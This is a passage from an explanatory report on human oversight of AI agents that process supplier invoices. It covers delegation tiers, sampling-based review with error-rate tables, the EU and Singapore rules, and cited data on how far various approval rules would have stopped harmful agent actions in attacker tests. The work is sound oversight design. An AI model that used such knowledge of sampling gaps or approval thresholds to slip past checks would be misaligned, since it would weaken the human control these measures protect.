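Narrowing is much faster, because one critical error lowers the tier at once and any team member can lower it without permission. Bara makes the rules unequal because companies under pressure tend to delegate more and more. This is a sensible precaution, but the number of cycles is a poor measure of how much work the AI has done. Five cycles with ten invoices each are weaker evidence than one cycle with 400, so a manager should also require a minimum number of invoices.

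The team records its decisions in a delegation register, which lists each type of task with its tier, its human owner, the evidence for the tier and the date of the last review. Small matched invoices and disputed ones would have separate entries. The register makes it harder for a clerk to hand work to an agent without the manager's knowledge, since HAIF treats any unregistered delegation as a violation.

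HAIF also requires teams to plan time for checking. For tier 2, Bara suggests setting aside 30 to 60 per cent of the time the task would take a person for checking, plus 15 to 30 per cent for specifying the task. If a clerk needs 40 hours a month to process 400 invoices by hand, specifying and checking the work would take 18 to 36 hours, so the agent would save between 4 and 22 hours. The saving should grow after the first month, because the specification hardly changes.

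HAIF classes financial errors as high-consequence and limits such work to tier 2, however good its record. A manager could argue that a $500 cap and a one-day hold reduce the consequence to medium, which would allow tier 3 for well-defined, easily checked work with a long record, but Bara does not settle this. Spinellis would not delegate final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions, though a payment the company can still cancel is not yet irreversible.

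Nobody has tested HAIF in the field. Bara illustrates it with an invented software team and describes its thresholds as estimates that need data. HAIF is useful as a list of decisions to make, but there is no evidence yet that teams using it make fewer serious mistakes.

### Reviewing a random sample

Suppose the manager accepts that argument for the 300 small invoices a month. HAIF suggests that teams without data start by checking 20 per cent, or 60 invoices. As before, a check costs $4 and finds 60 per cent of errors, and an error that reaches the one-day hold costs $115 on average. Checking 60 invoices instead of 300 saves $960 a month in checking costs.

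The manager also needs a rule for when to return to full review. Here, the clerk goes back to checking every invoice after finding two errors among the last 60 sampled, or one payment to a wrong account. The table shows how often a month's sample would contain the two errors that trigger the rule.

| True error rate | Wrong invoices a month | Extra cost of errors that full review would have caught | Chance of returning to full review |
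|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | $166 | 5% |
| 3% | 9 | $497 | 29% |
| 6% | 18 | $994 | 64% |
| 10% | 30 | $1,656 | 88% |

Sampling is worthwhile as long as the extra cost of errors stays below $960, which is true up to an error rate of about 5.8 per cent. The rule is not very precise around that point. If the true rate is 6 per cent, the rule has a 64 per cent chance of being triggered in the first month and an 87 per cent chance within two. An agent with an error rate of 1 per cent would trigger it unnecessarily about once in 20 months, which is tolerable.

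Full review also needs a rule for when to return to sampling. The clerk could switch back after finding no more than one error in 60 consecutive invoices. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate would pass that test 88 per cent of the time, and one with a 6 per cent rate only 12 per cent of the time.

The accounting software should choose the sample after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor the clerk can predict which invoices will be checked. Random sampling leaves four out of five invoices unchecked, so it is a poor defence against rare, expensive errors. A person should therefore check every invoice that comes from a new supplier or has changed bank details. The team should also count errors that turn up outside the sample. In Bara's invented scenario, the sampled work was all correct, but a faulty item appeared later and the team raised its sampling rate from 15 to 25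 per cent.

### Rules in the EU and Singapore

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but Article 14 requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It would not normally cover an agent that pays suppliers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

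The rules from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) deal with agents directly but are voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, describes them as guidance to organisations. The table draws on the first version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
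|---|---|---|
| Oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely | People approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and the organisation audits whether their approvals still work |
| Reversibility | People must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output | Reversibility is part of the risk assessment, and irreversible actions need approval |
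| Responsibility | The organisation using the system assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it (Article 26) | The organisation divides duties among leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and settles the rest in contracts with suppliers |

The right in Article 14 to reverse an output doesn't guarantee that its effects can be undone. A recruiter who can overrule a rejected application, for example, may still be unable to recall the rejection letter. The Singapore framework addresses this problem more directly because it takes into account what an action does and whether anyone can undo it. It lists deletions, sent communications and payments as examples of irreversible actions. Read strictly, the framework would require a person to approve every payment, even a $40 invoice, but it also describes an arrangement in which people approve only payments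 above a set amount.

IMDA also advises that requests for approval be short and clear, that users not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and that companies introduce agents gradually. The May 2026 update to its framework, version 1.5, drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the update includes case studies on automation bias and on agents from outside suppliers.

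HAIF is stricter about names than either text, requiring a named person to take responsibility for every piece of AI work before anyone uses it. In the invoice job, a supplier with a complaint would then have someone to ask for.

### What limits cost

One objection to limits on an agent is that they leave it saving little work. Waghmare and Sufi provide some evidence for this. They took records of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing test tasks, and counted where different approval rules would have stopped it. Under their own rule, only 119 of 770 successful, harmless runs (15 per cent) would have finished without the agent asking for approval. Letting the agent skip approval if it saved a copy first would have removed only one of 1,904 requests in harmless runs, because few of the actions were suitable.

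A looser rule that required approval only for the most serious actions let 312 of the 770 runs finish without any request. But in the records from tests where an attacker tried to misuse the agent, the looser rule would have stopped only 9 of 29 harmful actions, while the stricter rule would have stopped all 29. The stricter rule would have stopped 11 of those only because it treated web pages as a possible route for leaks.

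Close monitoring may also make an agent more expensive than a person for high-consequence tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. This is likely for an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email, because a sent message can't be taken back, so someone has to read each one before it goes out.

For much other work, limits can replace approvals. Signing all 400 memos takes almost 27 hours a month at four minutes each. With the cap and the hold in place, the manager can sign the 100 larger invoices and have a clerk check a sample of 60 small ones, which takes less than 11 hours at the same pace. No one reads the other 240 before they go through, which the company can accept because it has already limited what they can cost. The 11 hours do not include watching the payment queue.
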